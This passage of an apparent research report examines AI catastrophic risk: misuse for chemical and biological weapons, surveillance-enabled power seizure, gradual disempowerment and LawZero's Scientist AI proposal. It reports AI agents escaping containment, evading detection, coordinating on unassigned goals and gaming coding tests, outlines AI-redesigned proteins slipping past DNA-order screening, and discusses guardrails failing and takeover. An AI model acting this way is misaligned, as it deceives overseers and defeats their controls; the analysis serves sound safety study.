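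One reply to Carlsmith is that the machine needs only the ability, because a person can do the planning and already understands why power is useful. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own. Its makers chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years preparing.

Carlsmith's account arguably still applies as a matter of definition, because the person and the machine together have all the properties on his list. But prevention depends on whether the intent lies with the person or the program. Police can watch, deter and arrest a person, while engineers would have to deal with a program that seeks power by itself. A person can also direct only so many systems at once, a limit that an autonomous program would not have.

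### How a model could replace collaborators

Katja Grace and co-authors make a more specific version of the argument in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*. Until now, large projects have needed many people's labour, which has held back projects that most people would refuse to join, especially those that people would try to stop, such as genocide. If AI lets large projects go ahead with very little human labour, a few willing people will be enough, and attempts at mass destruction will be more likely to succeed.

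The size of a group matters partly because any member can expose the plot. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of reporting it to the police. A plot with 50 members would then have about an 8% chance of staying secret, and a plot with five members about a 77% chance.

A model that only answers questions can replace some of these people. It might replace a specialist who would explain why an experiment had failed, but someone still has to do the experiment. Specialists are probably the hardest people for such a group to recruit, so even this partial replacement could matter.

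AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument does not show how strong the effect is. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives some reason to doubt that it is strong. In the early 1990s the cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists who were willing to kill, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. (Its nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.) A model that only substituted for willing experts might therefore not be enough to make a biological attack succeed.

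### A drug-discovery program in reverse

The best-known demonstration of misuse involved a program that generates potential medicines, rather than a language model. The program, which belonged to the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, favours molecules that other models predict will have useful effects in the body and penalises those predicted to be toxic. When the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked the company how someone might misuse this technology, its researchers tried rewarding toxicity instead.

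*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, published in 2022 by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Ekins, reports that in less than six hours, on the company's own server, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and the models predicted that many of the new ones would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

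The set-up resembles AlphaEvolve in that one program proposes candidates and another scores them. The harmful goal came entirely from people, who only had to change what the score rewarded.

Nobody made any of the molecules, and the toxicity figures were predictions. In *A different shade of grey*, a critical response, von Csefalvay (2022) agrees that such programs are easy to misuse and says specialists had long known it. But he points out that no model could reliably assess whether a molecule was practical to make, and that many promising drug candidates fail at that stage or in trials. He expects virtually all of the 40,000 to be useless in practice. A shortage of candidates also never stopped people who wanted a chemical weapon, because they could choose from known ones.

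*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) reports that Urbina and colleagues were more worried about the later stages, because they considered the companies that make chemicals to order poorly regulated. Their experiment is good evidence that harmful designs are easy to generate, but it provides no evidence that an attacker could turn one into a weapon.

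The researchers withheld details of their method, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. Ekins has since asked whether anyone should have done the work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether chat models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The trial is close to a direct test of non-agentic misuse, because the models could only give advice and the participants did all the work themselves.

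The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five harmless tasks that together represent the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and switched off the models' safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

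The main measure was whether a participant completed all three of the core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully (regular attenders only) | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

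The P-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if the models made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the models did not significantly help people finish the core tasks. They may have helped with growing cells, where the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

The models appeared more helpful when the researchers measured partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of participants with models than without them reached the step. An analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a moderate benefit or a small disadvantage is plausible.

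The trial had less power to detect a benefit than planned. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish the core tasks, but only nine people in the whole trial did. With so few successes, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of producing a significant result even if the odds of finishing had doubled.

The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. Models often gave wrong answers when a task required analysing DNA sequences, and beginners would have struggled to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single language model, perhaps because technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

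Hong and colleagues warn that their result should not be treated as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training in using language models, and most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out. Later models are much stronger, and users are likely to become more skilled. The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, since participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one process.

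### What developers concluded in 2026

Developers publish their own assessments in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons.

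The second definition is close to the argument about collaborators. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached this higher threshold, but considered that much less clear than it had been for earlier models. The company thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic is unsure whether Mythos 5.1 meets even the lower threshold, but treats it as though it does. Biologists who explored catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, indicating that it would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. None of the experts gave it the top score, which is for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's.

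In a separate exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists. This supports the claim that a model can reduce the need for specialists, at least in planning.

The same tests also show why expertise still matters. The model produced over-optimistic plans, dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it, and presented guesses as figures. Experts tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. Novices in the laboratory trial had the same difficulty a year earlier with much weaker models. Anthropic cited these failures and a lack of original ideas as reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches a similar conclusion.

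By November the models had improved again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce plans made with Mythos 5.2 in a 16-hour exercise, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the higher threshold but doubts that this kind of testing would warn of a sudden change. He also complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would cross that threshold.

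EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capability. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found no distinct step change in biology. But SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

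Anthropic offers the same model under two names, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Strict filters also block legitimate science. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% because so many were false alarms, but kept its limits on fields such as virology.

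The people who get past the filters may be trained scientists rather than novices. In September, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) counts five such cases and notes that no law required the company to act. Much biological research has both peaceful and military uses, so the cases do not establish that any of the scientists intended to build a weapon. They do suggest that a trial with beginners covers only part of the risk, because trained scientists can already work in a laboratory and are better able to spot a model's mistakes.

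### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Someone who has a dangerous genetic sequence on a computer still needs physical DNA. Companies make DNA to order, and many screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens. Generative models for protein design can take a protein and propose others with a similar predicted shape but a different sequence, which this screening may not detect.

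In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a Microsoft-led study of how serious this weakness was. They used AI design tools to alter proteins that screening is supposed to catch, then ran the sequences through several screening programs, some of which missed many of them. The researchers told the programs' developers before publishing, and the developers' updates caught far more, though not all. The team made none of the proteins, so it did not establish how many of the redesigned versions would have worked.

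As with the drug-discovery program, the models only generated candidates, and people chose what to ask for. The study also shows that defenders can fix a specific weakness once they know about it. But the fix helps only where companies screen their orders, and Gounder describes gaps in both screening and federal rules.

General-purpose language models have so far been less reliable at this task. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA that would avoid screening and still assemble into a virus. The model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the test is a good guide to real danger, because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would.

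Designing a whole genome is harder than altering one protein. Also in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used models trained on genomes to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. Only a small minority of the designs they tested produced functioning viruses. The models' developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. This limits what an unmodified model can do, but someone with suitable data could train it further.

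### From mass casualties to existential catastrophe

Mass casualties alone do not make a catastrophe existential. Even an attack that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany, who might be able to rebuild.

Chemical weapons are poor candidates for an existential threat because they harm only the people they reach. An infectious disease is a more plausible one because it spreads by itself. But it would still have to reach isolated communities and people who shut themselves away, and resist every treatment and vaccine that the survivors could develop. None of the evidence about novices or expert planning shows whether that is possible.

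The case for existential risk is stronger if there are many attackers. AI Impacts describes a "vulnerable world", in which technology gives small groups great destructive power without giving everyone else a defence. If 1,000 groups each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a devastating attack, the chance of at least one attack would be about 10% in a year and 63% in a decade. Civilisation might have to recover from one attack while preparing for the next.

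The same models can help defenders find vaccines and detect outbreaks, so a general increase in research ability does not obviously favour attackers. Timing does favour them, because an attacker needs only one weapon to work, while defenders may need to make and distribute billions of doses. But defenders have far more money, laboratories and legitimate experts. Which side gains more will probably depend on whether governments prepare before an attack, since an AI-designed vaccine is of little use without factories to make it.

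### Seizing power with obedient systems

A small group could also cause an existential catastrophe by taking power and never giving it up, even without killing most people. In a 2016 passage that AI Impacts quotes, Karnofsky warned that AI could become an enormously powerful tool for "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions", with effects that might be permanent.

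Dictators also depend on collaborators, such as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, leak plans or change sides. If machines did the same work, people would have fewer opportunities to resist in these ways.

In a country of 10 million people who each send 50 messages a day, reading every message would take about 1.7 million analysts, assuming each can read 300 a day. A language model could read every message and label it as suspicious or not, without pursuing any goal from one message to the next. If it flagged one in 10,000, the government would need only about 167 analysts to read the flagged messages. The model would not have to be especially intelligent, and a person would still make every decision to arrest someone.

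Police would still have to make the arrests. To replace them, a group would need machines that patrol and use force, and those machines would be agents even if they had no goals of their own. A non-agentic model can therefore reduce the number of people a regime needs, but it probably cannot replace the people who carry weapons.

Obedience is also less certain than the argument assumes. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, so a model might refuse to help with a coup. But people inside an AI company can often use versions without these restrictions, as Anthropic's testers did with Mythos 5.1. A government that took control of the company might get the same access. Making AI follow instructions more reliably would not solve this problem, because the group wants reliable obedience. The systems would need some loyalty to the law, or limits that no single operator could remove.

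Another objection is that other people will have AI as well. Courts, armies and foreign governments could use it to detect or resist a takeover, so a group would need a large lead or control over systems its opponents depended on. It would then have to keep its position for generations. Past dictatorships have ended in revolts, disputed successions and defeats by other countries. AI surveillance might prevent many revolts, but it would not by itself settle who rules next or disarm a foreign rival. Lasting control of one country would also not be an existential catastrophe unless it spread to the rest of the world.

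Measures to stop people from using AI to build weapons can conflict with measures to stop people from using it to seize power. Withholding the strongest models from the public makes it harder for a small group to get help with a chemical or biological weapon. But it also gives the companies and governments that still have access an advantage over everyone else, which is one of the conditions for using AI to seize power.

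## Loss of human control through many separate uses of AI advice

People could also lose control of something important without anyone trying to take it. People lost control of the US stock market for about twenty minutes on 6 May 2010, in the flash crash. Trading programs following ordinary instructions drove prices down so fast that some shares in large companies sold for a penny.

### The flash crash

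The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staff of two US financial regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that afternoon, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-Mini contracts rise and fall with the overall stock market. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took twenty minutes. In an earlier sale, when people did some of the trading by hand, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

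The 9% rule treated heavy trading as a sign of many buyers. But the early buyers were probably mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long. They soon began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that much trading required the fund's program to sell over 2,400 more contracts. The program could therefore sell faster even as real buyers disappeared.

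The fall spread because other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares. Many firms' trading systems then paused automatically, which left some shares with almost no buyers.

In the regulators' account, nobody was trying to cause a crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed the same pattern as prices fell as it had over the previous three days. (US prosecutors later charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market that day, so not everyone's instructions were innocent.)

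At 2:45 p.m. a safety program at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices recovered, although the fund's program kept selling for several more minutes. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level.

The crash was reversible because the exchange had prepared a way to stop it and investors had their own estimates of what the companies were worth. They could easily see, for example, that a penny was the wrong price for a share in Procter & Gamble. The exchanges also had a record of every trade and the authority to cancel the worst ones.

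### From measurable targets to lost influence

A slower failure might be harder to notice and undo. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade voters, but it can't use the same method to help voters work out which candidate would be better for the country. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to favour the measurable goals.

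Suppose a city judges its police by the number of reported crimes. Better patrols would cut both crime and reports by 10%. A reporting form that takes an hour to complete would cut reports by 40% without reducing crime. A police chief who tries three ideas may find only the patrols, but a program that tests ten thousand ideas for their effect on the number of reports will probably find the form.

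People can notice the trick and choose a better measure, such as a survey of victims. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to repair unaided, so they turn to more machine-led trial and error, which also needs a measurable target. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a time.

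Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why institutions might allow this to happen. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less.
3. Competition punishes companies and countries that keep people making decisions when AI is faster or cheaper.
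4. Institutions that need people less can drift away from what people want, and AI helps them pursue other aims more effectively.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and government reinforce one another until people can no longer reverse them.

Under this argument, humans could lose control without any plot by AI systems or their owners, and people could remain comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues would still call the outcome an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently lost the ability to direct its own future.

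An institution's need for people matters because it gives them leverage. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, a strike by half the workforce could cost it 40% of its revenue. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes and workers only 10%, the same strike would cost 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison has limits, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

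Competition could slowly shift business away from companies where people review decisions. If two equally large companies grow by 5% and 8% a year, and the slower one lags because of this review, the slower one's share of their combined business falls from 50% to 36% in twenty years and to 20% in fifty. A law requiring human review at both companies would remove the difference, but only if foreign competitors had to follow it too.

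A government could respond to lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. That would protect living standards, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes the state, rather than the economy, responsible for supporting people, but does not restore their influence.

### If AI only gives advice

Kulveit and colleagues write that loss of control could come about "not by any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", but through people and institutions following their own incentives. However, many of their examples involve AI that replaces workers, officials and soldiers, and much of that AI would have to act by itself. These examples therefore only partly apply to non-agentic models, and the same is true of Christiano's scenario. According to a comment on a summary of his post, even the slow-moving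 first half of his story involves general, agentic AI.

Suppose instead that AI only answers questions. A minister asks a model which of three tax plans to choose, how to word the law and whether the courts would accept it. The minister can reject the advice but may have no good grounds for doing so, which was Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI. If ministers who reject the advice usually do worse, ministers will probably reject it less often. Parliament will still vote on the law, but most of its members may have asked a similar model how to vote.

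In this version of the argument, AI reduces the need for people much less. A model that only answers questions can replace some of the analysts, lawyers and consultants who advise a government, but not nurses, police officers or the crews who keep power stations running, so these people can still strike or refuse orders. Competition still pushes organisations to accept AI advice quickly, because one that spends a week checking each recommendation may lose to one that accepts it in a minute.

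Advice also creates a problem when many people get it from the same source. Suppose 1,000 towns face 20 similar decisions about flood defences. If each town hires its own consultant, who is wrong 5% of the time, about 50 towns will get any given decision wrong, and they can learn from the other 950. If all the towns ask one model that is wrong about one decision in 20, the average error rate is the same, but every town makes the same mistake at once. The mistake is then harder to discover because no neighbouring town has done better.

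As in the flash crash, separate users make choices that are each reasonable but together cause damage. But a person has to act on each recommendation before it has any effect, so the damage would usually build up more slowly and leave more time to notice it.

### Lost skill

People can refuse advice wisely only if they can still judge it. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can mark possible growths on the video for the doctor to examine. It does nothing else, so it is clearly non-agentic.

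In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced such software. They looked only at procedures done without AI, comparing the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| | Procedures without AI | Procedures that found an adenoma |
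|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the clinics introduced AI | 648 | 22.4% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they didn't randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, or something else may have changed over those months.

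The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill, although *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes a prospective Norwegian trial designed to look for it. Some evidence suggests that AI instead helps beginners build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors.

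Doctors who lose some skill in three months can presumably get it back with practice, but a profession that stopped training people would find it harder to recover. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in skills they think AI will soon replace. This could happen before AI is good enough to replace those skills. Studies of individual doctors can't measure how likely that is.

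### Persuasion

A model that gives advice might also change what people want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or a model.

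The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and AI by about 21p.

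AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to a human debater's speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false, which is worrying for anyone who relies on people to judge advice by reading it.

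The effects faded, however. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These participants had agreed to hold a conversation about politics, which most people rarely do with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 US voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

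The secret campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which would mean about 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, which would mean about 21 points.

One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it do so. The researchers then added suggested topics and economic news to the platform, but 40% still never saw a mention. If the campaign affected only the people who saw one, its effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

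The result is good evidence that a company could not easily shift opinion by slipping arguments into unrelated conversations. It is weaker evidence about biased advice, because people who ask for advice raise the subject themselves. In a side experiment closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them and even-handedly to the rest. The favourable version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the secret campaign on basic income, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. None of these experiments tested officials or managers making decisions with serious consequences, who might check the advice more carefully or be too busy to check it at all.

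### AI as a normal technology

In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and reorganising work around it are separate processes, and the last is usually slow. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control as their jobs shift towards specifying and supervising what AI does.

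The aftermath of the flash crash fits this view. Within weeks, the SEC announced automatic trading pauses for every share in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Caution isn't always a competitive disadvantage either. California suspended the self-driving car company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner later closed the service.

Adoption figures from 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since most institutions are still far from needing AI to make decisions. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026)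 found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

But averages can hide heavy reliance in the places that matter most. According to the Census figures, over 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, and AI companies have handed work over to it much faster. A national average also doesn't measure how often ministers, judges or central bankers follow a model's advice. The disempowerment argument is about a gradual process, so slow adoption delays the outcome without ruling it out.

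Slow adoption helps most if people use the extra time to respond, and they have usually responded to failures they could see. Regulators acted after the flash crash because something had obviously gone wrong. People would get no such signal from a police force that reported less crime every year while actual crime stayed the same.

### What would make the loss permanent

The best-supported step in the argument is that pursuing a measure too strongly can defeat its purpose. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used workarounds in programming tests, and people have long done similar things to meet official targets. Historical evidence also supports the claim that a government treats people better when it needs them, though Norway's example suggests that established laws and habits can provide some of the same protection.

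The weakest step is the last one, in which separate losses reinforce one another across the world until nobody can reverse them. Kulveit and colleagues offer plausible mechanisms for this, but no measurements. Some pressures would work against it. For example, companies that sell to the public need customers with money, so they might support policies that protect incomes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption.

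For the outcome to be permanent, people would have to lose the protections that ended the flash crash. They would need to have no independent way to tell that things were going badly, or be unable to manage without the systems causing the harm. The problem would also have to be global, because a country that had kept its skills and institutions could show others what they had lost and help them recover. Christiano doubts that such a country would last, because he expects any state that holds back to fall behind economically and militarily.

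Carl Shulman argued in a comment on Christiano's post that halfway outcomes are unstable. People who still have AI that mostly does what they want will use it to reverse the damage, he argued, while people who have lost the power to reverse it will go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano agreed that the gradual decline could be short, perhaps lasting only a year or so before AI systems took over.

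If AI only advises, the loss of control is unlikely to become permanent. People would still grow the food, run the power stations and carry the weapons, so a population that wanted to change course could, though its decisions would be worse while it relearned how to make them. People would lose that option if governments and companies gave those jobs to machines, which an AI adviser might well recommend if asked how to cut costs.

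## Scientist AI: a non-agentic system proposed as the safe alternative

Most leading developers now build agents, but in 2025 a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed Scientist AI, a very capable system with no goals. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal, is working on it. The group intends it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents before they take effect, and find out how to build superintelligent AI safely.

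### Bengio's case against current training

In September 2026, Bengio tried to explain a series of recent incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* AI agents had broken out of their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

He blames both main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, so it picks up patterns of goal-seeking along with the facts. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, and afterwards the model behaves as if the rewards were still coming. Some rewards depend on the approval of human raters, whom a model can flatter or deceive. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* similarly argues that training a chatbot to please people trains it to "care" about the consequences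 of its outputs.

Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system that searches well for ways to reach its goals will tend to find these strategies. Agents with overlapping goals also have a reason to cooperate. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

He presents these claims as hypotheses. The claim about reinforcement learning has better support, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programming workarounds were a clear case of a model doing what earned rewards. The claim about imitation is harder to test on these incidents because leading agents are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning causes most of the harm, an ordinary pre-trained model might already be fairly safe, and there would be less need for the new kind of predictor he proposes.

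Bengio thinks imitation is a problem too, so he wants a system that explains people instead of copying them. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

### How it would answer a question

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what and assigns each a probability. An inference machine uses these theories to calculate the probability of an answer.

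Suppose fish died in a lake last summer. The local council asks how likely this is to happen again if farmers stop using fertiliser near the shore. One theory is that fertiliser fed algae, which used up the oxygen. Another is that hot weather reduced the oxygen. The world model weighs them by a version of Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−length) × P(data | theory)

The length is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, and each extra bit halves the theory's starting probability. If the fertiliser theory takes 20 bits and the heat theory takes 22, the fertiliser theory starts out four times as probable. If the lake's records are twice as likely under the heat theory, the fertiliser theory ends up only twice as probable, with probability 2/3 to the heat theory's 1/3.

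The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions. If the fertiliser theory gives a 10% chance of more deaths after a ban, and the heat theory gives 70%, the answer is:

2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 70% = 30%

A system that picked only the best theory would have output 10%. Bengio and colleagues consider such overconfidence dangerous, especially in a system that judges whether an action is safe.

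A newspaper may also have blamed a chemical plant. A language model trained on the article learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would instead record that the newspaper made this claim on a certain date, and treat its truth as something to work out. LawZero calls this step contextualisation.

No computer can list every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, but they admit that the search for theories may miss good ones, just as human science does.

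### Keeping goals out

The system would have no memory between questions, and its only action would be to give probabilities. It would be trained on a fixed dataset, with no reward for anything that happened in the world afterwards.

Each question would also have only one correct answer. A chatbot can choose among thousands of acceptable replies, which leaves room for a hidden preference to influence the choice. In the lake example, any answer other than 30% is an error that further training should reduce. (A self-contradictory question has no correct probability, so the system should refuse it.)

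A theory could contain a hidden agenda, but Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because the agenda would make the theory longer. Ten extra bits would cut the theory's starting probability by a factor of 1,024. This argument is less reassuring about the neural network that approximates the theories, because nobody writes down its internal workings as a short theory.

A reader of Bengio and colleagues' forum summary thought they drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems, because a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest. The reader also doubted that the system's answers would be unique in practice, since several world models might fit the data equally well but give different answers to questions that people can't check.

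A reply in the same discussion defended the proposal by arguing that the risk is a matter of degree. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, especially distant ones that the system reaches through many actions in the world. A system rewarded according to a company's share price over several years would be at the dangerous end of the range, and Scientist AI would be near the other end. This claim is more modest than "safe by design" and easier to defend.

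### LawZero's work in 2026

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system as a generator that proposes explanations and arguments, and an estimator that estimates how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it can reject any self-serving arguments the generator produces. But the generator could still mislead by omitting an explanation, which the estimator might then not take into account.

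In July, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a formal safety case. They consider a predictor dangerous if its answers would make some serious harm too likely even after a guardrail had blocked the risky ones. Their main theorem limits the chance of getting such a predictor by accident:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

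If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

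The reason for expecting R to be tiny is that a disaster such as an AI takeover would require many coordinated errors. Suppose the guardrail would have to approve 20 dangerous steps and had a 10% chance of wrongly approving each. If the errors were independent, the chance of approving all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But one false belief, such as that a certain computer system is secure, could lead the guardrail to approve every step. If the training data support that belief, the theorem offers no protection, because it compares the predictor with an ideal reasoner using the same data, not with the truth.

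They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it. A network might develop internal goals because the machinery behind them also helps it predict, and C could then be large. They accept that some of a network's beliefs may never appear in its explanations, but argue that a hidden goal would still have to show up either there or as a pattern of errors that training works to remove.

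The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on its assumptions, and the system it describes is unfinished. The safety case lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no complete algorithm. It also requires developers to train the predictor from scratch rather than from an existing language model. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March that much work remained and that they were testing each component at increasing scales.

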